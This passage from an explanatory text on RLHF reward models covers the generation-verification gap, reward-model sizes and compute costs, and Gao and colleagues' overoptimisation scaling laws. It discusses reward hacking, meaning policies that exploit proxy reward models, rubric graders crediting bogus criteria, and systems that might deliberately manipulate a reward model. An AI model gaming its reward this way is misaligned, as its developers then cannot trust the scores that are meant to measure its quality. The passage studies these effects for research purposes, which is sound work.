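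But a comparison gives the developer much less information than a written answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit, the choice between two options. A written answer gives the policy hundreds of words to imitate. So comparisons are cheaper per label but not always per unit of information, which is one reason to use written answers early in training, when the policy still has much to learn about what an answer should look like.

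Judging a response can take as long as writing one when the response doesn't include its working. If two responses to a tax question give different amounts and no explanation, the annotator has to calculate the tax to choose between them, and by then could have written the answer.

### Measuring the generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model is better at recognising good responses than at producing them. The two abilities need a common scale, since accuracy at writing and accuracy at judging aren't directly comparable. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, solved this by measuring how much the model's judgements improve its own output:

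gap = average quality after filtering − average quality before filtering

A model writes many responses to each prompt, scores them, and keeps only the high-scoring ones. If 40% of the original responses are correct and 52% of those kept are correct, the gap is 12 percentage points. Song's team also used a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest possible improvement. If every prompt had the same success rate in this example, the relative gap would be 12/60, or 20%.

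The team tested models from three families, with up to 72 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 responses per prompt and judged every response once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained little or nothing under most judging methods. With some methods, such as writing a short justification followed by a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models make fewer errors to remove.

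Two other tasks, Natural Questions and 4-by-4 sudoku, produced very different results. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions. In sudoku, a checker only has to confirm that no number repeats in any row, column or box. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models, with the gap in percentage points.

| Model size | Correct answers to factual questions | Gap | Correct sudoku solutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
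| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On factual questions, filtering hardly helped at any size. If a model hasn't learned a fact, reading its own wrong answer gives it little new information. On sudoku, filtering almost tripled the accuracy of the largest model and did nothing for the smaller ones. Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, but a model benefits from that only if it can reliably follow the checking procedure.

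Song and colleagues also used one model to judge another's responses. For a given policy, a more capable judge produced a larger gap. The gap shrank when the same judge assessed a more capable policy, because that policy's remaining errors were harder to detect. A small judge can therefore save computing power, but its choices may not improve a stronger policy's output.

The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song's team repeatedly trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own responses, filtered by the models' own judgements. The responses became less varied. Single attempts were correct more often, but the chance of finding at least one correct answer among many attempts fell. The team suggests that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them.

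Creative writing has no answer key, so any measurement of it depends on someone's taste. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write several stories per prompt, compare every pair of their own stories, and pick the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, the reference judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was always larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. This could partly reflect tastes that the Qwen models share with GPT-5.2. The team then trained the smaller model on its own comparisons, introducing a list of criteria one at a time. Human evaluators preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time, which is better evidence that the judgements contained something useful to people.

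### Facts that models recognise but can't recall

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a clear gap on factual questions, where Song's team had earlier found almost none. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked each model to supply the answer, confirm the correct answer and reject a wrong one, using question formats that had not appeared in training.

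The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. But after the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked, yet accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model like this, used as a judge, would give good marks to outdated answers.

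The difference from Song's result comes largely from the choice of wrong answers. Song's team had each model judge answers it had just written. If a model writes that the capital of France is London, it probably gives London a high probability, and may well accept that answer when judging it. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, and they note that "Banana" would be much easier to reject than "London". Their main measure suits a user who asks a chatbot to check a claim, while Song's is more relevant to a policy that has to improve by judging its own answers.

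Guessing also affects the comparison. A model that guesses at random is right half the time when accepting or rejecting claims, but almost never when naming someone or something. If only 10% of the claims are wrong, a model that accepts every claim scores 90%. Davidson's team therefore defines the usefulness of verification as how far its accuracy exceeds that of the best trivial strategy.

To see whether the pattern holds for larger models, the researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little written coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could do both. A reward model is therefore most likely to help with facts that appeared in training often enough to be recognised but too rarely to be recalled.

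### Models that write better than people but judge worse

West and colleagues, in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), seem at first to have found the opposite of a generation-verification gap. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets for tasks such as dialogue, summarisation and common-sense reasoning. Each model either wrote a response, which people then marked, or picked the correct response from several options. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing responses but worse at choosing them.

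This compares models with people, so it doesn't show that the models judged worse than they wrote. A model that scores 90% at writing and 92% at choosing still fits the paradox if people score 85% and 98%. In the image tests, the models chose more accurately than they generated, though people chose more accurately still. For RLHF, the finding is a reason not to replace human judges with a model just because the model writes well.

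The wrong options mattered as much in this study as in Davidson's. On a news summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always picked the correct summary when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. People were accurate in both cases. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the 19% is weak evidence about current judges. The choice of alternatives still matters, because training keeps replacing a policy's obvious mistakes with less obvious ones.

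### The dispute over evaluation in general

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early plan for training AI systems with learned rewards, Jan Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks people want to solve, evaluating the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For tasks too hard to evaluate directly, they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which developers train assistants on easier tasks and then use them to help people evaluate harder ones.

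In a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth used the halting problem as a counterexample to the general claim. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, since a single line that prints a word will do, but no algorithm can determine whether any given program stops. Wentworth also pointed out that the usual examples of easy checking, such as Hamiltonian cycles, come from NP, a class that includes only problems with easily checked solutions, so they are weak evidence about problems outside the class.

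Developers can make it easy to check that a program stops by asking for a proof along with the program and rejecting anything without a valid proof. However, the evaluator will then reject some good programs, and the policy has to write proofs as well. Many everyday tasks also have no equivalent of a proof; for example, no short certificate can show that a piece of career advice is good.

Another reply is that preference training only needs a ranking of the responses a policy actually writes. An annotator may not be able to tell whether either of two programs is free of bugs, but can still see that one crashes. This is a good reason to expect reward models to be useful early in training, but a weaker one once the policy has stopped making errors that annotators can see.

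Saunders and colleagues had a model write criticisms of its own answers to help people evaluate them. They also compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers, using either the model's own estimate of whether an answer had flaws or the severity of the flaws its criticisms pointed out. Both methods usually improved on a single answer, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. Selecting by the model's estimate worked better on summarisation, while selecting by its criticisms worked better on addition and reading comprehension. A model's estimate can therefore reflect a problem that its criticisms leave out, and an annotator who sees only the criticisms may miss it.

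The practical disagreement is about which kind of task a developer faces. Wentworth's example shows that judging a response isn't always easier than writing one, but Leike's team didn't claim that it always is. The example doesn't show how common tasks are where it isn't, and neither do the experiments with mathematics, facts and stories, because researchers chose those tasks partly because the results were easy to measure.

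### Hidden flaws and late flaws

In the earlier example, an annotator who knew the South African president's name could easily spot the wrong answer. But finding a flaw can also be harder than writing the answer. Saunders's team asked contractors to write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, then asked other annotators to find as many problems as they could, with no time limit. These annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could see eight criticisms written by a model. The criticisms made them more thorough but no faster, and about 71% of the problems they reported were valid, compared with 73% without help.

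These detection rates show how hidden flaws could affect comparisons. Suppose an annotator compares a sound summary with a flawed one, and always prefers the sound one if they find the flaw. If the two otherwise look equally good, an annotator who misses the flaw picks at random. At a 27% detection rate, 63.5% of the labels are then correct, and enough labels will still teach the reward model the right order. But if the flawed summary looks better, for instance because it makes a confident claim that the source doesn't support, everyone who misses the flaw picks it. Then only 27% of the labels are correct, or 45% with the model's criticisms. Both figures are below half, so buying more labels doesn't help, as with any error that annotators share.

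Training can also change the mix of flaws. Suppose 20 of a policy's 100 responses have a visible flaw and another 10 have a hidden one. If training removes only the responses with visible flaws, 10 of the remaining 80 have a hidden flaw, so the share has risen from 10% to 12.5%. If hidden flaws also make responses more appealing, training will make those flaws even more common. Judging may therefore have a smaller advantage over writing at the end of training than developers measured at the start.

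Some flaws are impossible for an annotator to find when judging a response. A business plan can fail because the market later changes, and a software design can look fine until someone has to extend it. Saunders's team gives the example of asking how to solve climate change. Evaluating the answer may require asking complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change. Breaking the evaluation into smaller questions doesn't make it easier if they are as hard as the original.

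A developer could wait for the outcome and use it as the label, but that could take years, and by then the policy would be producing different answers. If annotators label the answer straight away, they have to predict the outcome, which may be the hardest part of writing a good answer.

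## How large have developers made the reward model, and what does its size cost?

If recognising a good response is easier than writing one, a small reward model might be enough to train a much larger policy. In 2022, OpenAI used a reward model with about 3% as many parameters as its largest policy. Some later developers have also used reward models smaller than the policy, while others have used larger ones, in at least one case nine times the policy's size.

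### Small verifiers with large generators

Some early evidence comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which used a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems to train verifiers, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The team trained a generator to write solutions, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on those marks. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest (best-of-n with n = 100). This helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger and taking a single answer from it.

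Cobbe's team usually made the generator and the verifier the same size, mostly 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. When they varied the sizes separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Both arrangements need about the same amount of computation, so extra parameters were more useful in the generator.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics instead of checking each solution thoroughly, which would explain why a small verifier does so well. A larger generator also produces more correct solutions among the 100, which makes it easier for any verifier to pick one.

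The experiment didn't train a policy against the verifier, though. A crude rule may sort a fixed generator's solutions well enough, but reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards solutions that the rule scores too highly. The marks also came from known answers, so we can't infer much from the result about how much size helps a model learn from human comparisons.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. All three trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, with a value model of the same size. Sharing one reward model made it easier to see the effect of a larger policy.

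The team also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, which could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons. But their training was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for the value model. PPO would also have needed far more compute with a reward model and a value model of that size. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

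That last result is the best argument for a small reward model, but Ouyang's team reports it in half a sentence without figures. The other two reasons depend heavily on the value model, so they matter less to a developer who uses GRPO.

Instability may also be fixable. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its chatbot. The reward model's scores swung widely during training, so the team added the squares of the scores to the loss, which pulls the scores towards zero. Their largest reward model had 32 billion parameters.

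### Llama 2 and shared knowledge

Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chat models, so each reward model is the same size as its checkpoint. Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward model to have the same knowledge as the chat model, because a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations (claims the chat model has invented).

Suppose a user asks when an obscure company was founded. Annotators who check the facts would give the correct year a reward of 2, an admission of ignorance 1, and a wrong year 0. A reward model that has learned the year can score the responses the same way, but one that hasn't learned it can't distinguish a correct year from a wrong one and has to give both roughly the average reward for such answers. If 80% of the years in its training data were correct, that average is 1.6.

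If the policy has only a 5% chance of guessing the year, a guess earns 0.1 on average from a reward model that can distinguish right years from wrong ones. Admitting ignorance earns 1, so training favours the admission. A reward model that can't distinguish them gives 1.6 to any confident year, so training leads the policy to make one up.

This is an argument against a reward model that knows less than the policy, which is a risk when the reward model is much smaller. It doesn't require the two models to be the same size. In the example, a reward model with more knowledge than the policy causes no harm, because it still penalises wrong guesses.

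InstructGPT's results suggest that the risk isn't always serious. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25% of the time. Training on example answers raised this to 27%, and RLHF with the small reward model raised it to 69%. However, a 6-billion-parameter model may well have learned about common misconceptions. The test is weaker evidence about obscure facts, where the gap between what small and large models have learned is probably wider.

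Meta also avoided generating and scoring responses separately for each policy size. It ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model, then trained the smaller ones on the responses that the reward model had selected. This could bring back the mismatch in another form, because a small policy is trained to repeat facts that only the large one had learned.

### Choices in 2025 and 2026

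*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a reward model with 72 billion parameters for policies of 8 and 14 billion. The team found that larger reward models were more robust to responses unlike their training data, while smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality. Training used GRPO, so the large reward model didn't require a large value model as well.

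The online retailer Shopee did the opposite with CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a policy with hundreds of billions of parameters. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), its generative reward model, which writes out its verdict as text, had only 8 billion. When a reference answer was available, the reward model only had to decide whether the policy's response was at least as good, and the response earned a reward of 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. This is easier than scoring a response on its own, which may be why a small model was enough.

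*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) used Qwen-30B-A3B for both the policy and the reward model. This mixture-of-experts model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The paper compared two reward models of this size, one trained only to reach the right verdict and the other trained to give sound reasons for it as well. The second produced a 7% gain in creative writing over the first, so changing what a reward model learns can improve the policy without making either model larger.

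Some developers use an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes RLHF with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, instead of one trained in-house or on new human labels. Its developers took prompts from HH-RLHF but didn't use its preference labels to train the policy. Developers who do this pay nothing for annotation but can choose only among the sizes that others have released.

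| Source | Policy parameters | Reward model parameters | Reward model relative to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | 6 billion | 4.6, 1 and 0.03 times |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 8 and 14 billion | 72 billion | 9 and 5 times |
| *Each Prompt Matters* | Hundreds of billions | 8 billion | Less than 0.1 times |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 30 billion | 30 billion | 1 time |

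These figures show no standard ratio. They come from developers who chose to publish their methods, and none of the projects covers the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Operations per response token

By the earlier estimate, a model performs about 2 operations per parameter to read or write a token. Training on a token takes about 6, because the optimiser also has to run backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change. For each response token, one PPO step then involves this work:

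| Model | Work | Operations per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generate the token, then update | 2 + 6 |
| Reference copy | Calculate the token's original probability | 2 |
| Reward model | Read the token | 2 |
| Value model | Predict the reward, then update | 2 + 6 |

Let P be the number of parameters in the policy and R the number in the reward model. If the value model is the same size as the reward model, the total number of operations per response token is:

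PPO: 10P + 10R

GRPO with a reference copy: 10P + 2R

GRPO without one: 8P + 2R

The next table applies these formulas to several pairs of sizes. The middle columns give billions of operations per response token.

| Policy and reward model | Method | Policy side | Reward side | Increase from the reward side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion and 6 billion | PPO | 1,750 | 60 | 3% |
| 175 billion and 175 billion | PPO | 1,750 | 1,750 | 100% |
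| 175 billion and 175 billion | GRPO with reference | 1,750 | 350 | 20% |
| 14 billion and 72 billion | GRPO without reference | 112 | 144 | 129% |
| 8 billion and 72 billion | GRPO without reference | 64 | 144 | 225% |

A reward model as large as the policy doubles the number of operations under PPO but increases it by only a fifth under GRPO, which has no value model. Most of the extra computation that Ouyang's team avoided would have come from the value model. The smaller increase under GRPO may have made larger reward models more attractive to later developers.

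The estimates assume that each model uses all its parameters for every token, that the reward model reads the whole response, and that the optimiser makes one pass over each batch. They leave out the prompt and the attention mechanism. Ouyang's team made a single pass, but with four passes, updates take 24 operations per parameter instead of 6, which raises the policy side's compute to 28P. An equal-sized reward model then adds only 7% under GRPO.

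InstructGPT's training also required computation that the formulas omit. To preserve the policy's general abilities, the team mixed in eight examples of pretraining text for every response. If each example was as long as a response, this added 48 operations per policy parameter. The small reward model and its value model would then have added only 0.6% to the total, while full-sized ones would have added 17%.

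The reward model may also process far fewer tokens than the policy generates. The policies in *Nemotron-Cascade* often reasoned at length before answering, but the reward model received only the final answer. If that answer makes up a tenth of the tokens, the 72-billion-parameter reward model adds 22.5% to the operations for the smaller policy and 13% for the larger one, instead of 225% and 129%.

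Comparing responses in pairs instead increases the compute the reward model needs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both describe a generative reward model built on Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token. In the later project, the reward model compared every pair of responses to a prompt. With the 16 responses per prompt used for Nemotron 3 Nano, this would mean reading each response 15 times, as calculated earlier, and would raise the compute for reading from 2R to 30R. If the reward model used as many parameters per token as the policy, this would be three times the compute of the whole policy side under GRPO with a reference copy. The reasoning the reward model writes before each verdict would require further compute.

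### Time and memory

Operation counts understate how long token-by-token generation takes. If the policy, reference copy, reward model and value model are all the same size, generation accounts for 2 of the 20 operations per parameter, or 10%, but Hou and colleagues found that it took more than 80% of the time in PPO training.

If generation takes 80% of the time and the other 18 operations share the rest evenly, the 10 operations for the reward model and value model take about 11% of the total. Adding these two models to the policy and reference copy therefore makes the run about 12.5% longer, even though it doubles the number of operations.

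All the models have to fit in the chips' memory. For InstructGPT, Ouyang's team stored each parameter in two bytes and kept a more precise four-byte copy. The optimiser, Adam, also tracks two running averages for each parameter. If these take four bytes each and the gradient takes two, a model in training needs 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for a frozen model.

A 175-billion-parameter policy and its reference copy then need 3,150 gigabytes. The 6-billion-parameter reward model and value model add 108 gigabytes, and all four models fit on 41 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If the reward model and value model are as large as the policy, the total rises to 6,300 gigabytes and the minimum to 79 chips. Under GRPO, a 175-billion-parameter reward model adds 350 gigabytes, and the minimum is 44 chips.

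For the 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA policy, the same method gives 128 gigabytes for the policy and 144 for the frozen reward model. The reward model is nine times larger but needs only slightly more memory, because it requires no optimiser state. A mixture-of-experts reward model reduces the number of operations but not the memory needed. Qwen3-235B-A22B takes up 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, even though it uses less than a tenth of its parameters for each token.

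The method gives minimum figures, since it leaves out the intermediate results that each model stores while it runs. For a 32-billion-parameter policy with reward and value models of the same size, it gives 1,152 gigabytes of memory, or 15 chips. Hou's team put the practical requirement at 8 or 16 servers with eight chips each, running for two to three days. Some of those 64 or 128 chips hold intermediate results, and others let the run finish in a reasonable time.

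### The cost of a run compared with the cost of labels

Those figures come to about 3,000 to 9,200 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for Llama 2, one PPO run would cost roughly $6,000 to $18,000. Hou's team trained its reward models on 221,866 comparisons, which would cost about $222,000 at $1 each, the bottom of Lambert's range. The team may have paid less, because it hired annotators to judge mostly Chinese text, but it didn't publish their rates.

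At these prices, the labels cost as much as 12 to 36 complete runs. A developer who does only a few runs would save little by choosing a small reward model, and a larger one might learn more from the labels. A small model would save more for a team that does dozens of runs to find good settings, because the team pays for computing on every run but can reuse the labels.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

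Larger reward models usually predict held-out preferences better, but the gains are modest. Touvron's team found that larger models were generally more accurate when trained on the same amount of data. Hou's team estimated the accuracy of the Llama 2 reward models and listed these estimates beside its own results. The table adds NVIDIA's scores on RewardBench. The tests differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

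| Reward models | 6–7 billion | 13–14 billion | 32 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | About 61% | About 61% | – | About 64% |
| ChatGLM | 59% | – | 65% | – |
| NVIDIA, on RewardBench | 92.0% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 95.2% |

Hou and colleagues may be too pessimistic in calling the gain from size marginal and taking it as a sign that scaling has limits. Guessing scores 50%, so going from 59% to 65% raises the advantage over guessing from 9 points to 15. Disagreement between annotators also limits how high the score can go.

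The test pairs came from tasks in a human evaluation with 400 instructions. If there were about 400 pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so much of a 6-point difference could be due to chance.

NVIDIA's comparison is the cleanest of the three. The team trained four sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5-Instruct, on 82,000 preference pairs. The error rate on RewardBench fell from 8% for the smallest model to just under 5% for the largest, a reduction of about 40%. Accuracy on the hardest chat pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.7%.

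The choice of base model can matter as much as its size. In the same tests, a reward model built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 91.7% with its reasoning mode off, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and only 46.4% with it on. NVIDIA's team suspects that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code rather than general preferences. A version of the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, that had already trained on 15 million preference examples learned faster at first but finished about a point below the version without that earlier training.

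*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the benefit of size also depends on the type of reward model. Models that output a single number were better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved only slightly up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The comparison included reward models from other developers, so differences in training data may explain some of this. One 8-billion-parameter model that outputs a number averaged 68.7% across seven benchmarks, almost as high as the 69.2% of Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship general model.

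How much these gains are worth depends on whether they carry over to the policy. Touvron's team expected them to, other things being equal. NVIDIA's team found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't necessarily lead to the best policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which paired judges and policies of 4 billion parameters each, likewise found that the most accurate judge doesn't always train the strongest policy. A developer can use held-out accuracy to rule out weak reward models, but has to train policies with the better ones to choose among them.

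## How does reward-model size limit how far a policy can be optimised?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how reliable reward models of many sizes remain when a policy is optimised against them, which held-out accuracy doesn't show. Most later work on the question builds on their experiment.

### A reward model in place of annotators

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because they have to judge the policy's responses at many points in many training runs. Gao's team instead used the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised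 a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of candidates grew.

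| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the right answer highest among 10 candidates, but scored another answer higher when there were more candidates. The gold model also made a mistake when it scored the pothole above the sponge. Results from single prompts are noisy like this, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts.

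### The two laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Roughly, a determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it.

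The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the results well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy. The team kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

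PPO takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. A policy can change in many ways that increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

### Finding the peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward peaks at a²/(4b).

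For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that point the bracketed term, a − b·log d, equals b, so the peak gold reward is b·exp(a/b − 1).

The coefficients in the next table are invented, to show what happens when b halves.

| Method | a | b | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
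|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.1 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.4 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.125 | 403 | 2.5 |

In best-of-n, halving b doubles the highest gold reward but quadruples the KL divergence needed to reach it. If that divergence rises from 4 to 16, the number of candidates needed per prompt rises from about 150 to about 24 million, so the developer may never reach the new maximum in practice. The smaller b still helps a great deal, because with 1,000 candidates it would raise the gold reward from 0.76 to 1.35.

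In reinforcement learning, the divergence at the peak depends exponentially on a/b. Cutting b by only 10%, from 0.25 to 0.225, raises that divergence from 7.4 to 11.5. A small error in the estimate of b therefore makes the predicted peak badly wrong, and a developer would be unwise to pick a stopping point from the formula alone.

### What a larger reward model changes

With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In best-of-n, a also changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning a hardly changed, so one value worked for every proxy and only b had to vary with size. Larger proxies therefore allowed more optimisation before the peak, and the peak was higher. The logarithmic trend can't continue forever, because b would eventually reach zero and the formula would predict no overoptimisation.

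The laws give the gold reward at a certain distance but not how long training takes to get there. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives its responses very similar scores. It reports that a more accurate reward model can therefore produce a worse policy within a fixed training budget, and that different policies did best with different reward models. A larger reward model may raise the peak gold reward and still be the worse choice for a short training run.

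More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss down to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Collecting new labels therefore helped much more than repeating the same ones. Larger proxies improved faster above the threshold but didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it. Gao's team warned that this last result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

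The team also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one reached that loss with more parameters and the other with more data. They found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer could choose whichever is cheaper, a larger reward model or more labels.

### Signal, noise and the downturn

Some of the shortfall in gold reward arises even if the proxy has no systematic fault. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. Choosing the highest score then partly selects for a lucky Z. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score s is:

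E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

On average, the share of a rise in proxy score that is real equals the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real differences in quality. If signal and noise have equal variance, that share is half. For example, suppose signal and noise each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the response with the highest proxy score is chosen from 16. Its expected proxy score is about 2.5, but its expected gold reward is only 1.25. With a noiseless proxy, the expected gold reward would be 1.77.

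In this model the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. If this noise were the only problem, a developer could optimise without limit and discount the score. The noise therefore doesn't explain the downturn, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to the drift described earlier, away from the responses the proxy was trained on.

The team links the noise to the coefficient a and the drift away from the training data to the coefficient b. If that is right, making a reward model larger mainly makes it more reliable on unfamiliar responses, at least in reinforcement learning, where the coefficient a barely changed with size. However, this interpretation is based on fitted curves, and the experiment didn't measure the two causes separately.

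### Do larger policies overoptimise more?

InstructGPT's developers used one small reward model for policies of different sizes, which would be risky if a larger policy were better at finding the reward model's mistakes. Gao's team tested policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters, which is 100 times smaller than the first policy and 500 times smaller than the second.

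The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and, as one would expect, gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. This surprised the team, who had expected a larger policy to peak much sooner or to make better use of the same number of training steps. The larger policy actually had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps.

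They offer one possible explanation, which follows from the formula for the ideal policy given earlier, π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). The starting policy supplies π₀ and the reward model supplies r. A larger policy improves π₀, the model of how people write answers, but does not change r.

The result suggests that developers don't need a larger reward model just because the policy has grown. The case for keeping a small one is limited, though, because a better policy gains less from the same reward model, and at some point the gain may not be worth the cost of training. The result also comes from only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, which is weak evidence for a rule about policies hundreds of times larger.

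Later evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts. A small model, GPT-4o mini, marked each response against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the marks. The panel rated the larger policies higher. It also rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly credited during training, and that share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes. This agrees with Gao's result, although the reward model is of a very different kind.

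*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a contrary result in one of its two settings, where larger policies peaked earlier. When trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. Against a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict, larger policies scored higher. The peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so the 8-billion-parameter policy may just have moved away from its starting point faster. Even so, a developer who switches to a larger policy but stops at the same step as before could train past the peak.

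*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews how safety problems change with model size, cites older work in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable agents. Gao's team warned that their scaling laws might not hold for systems that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their own policies were too weak to do.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

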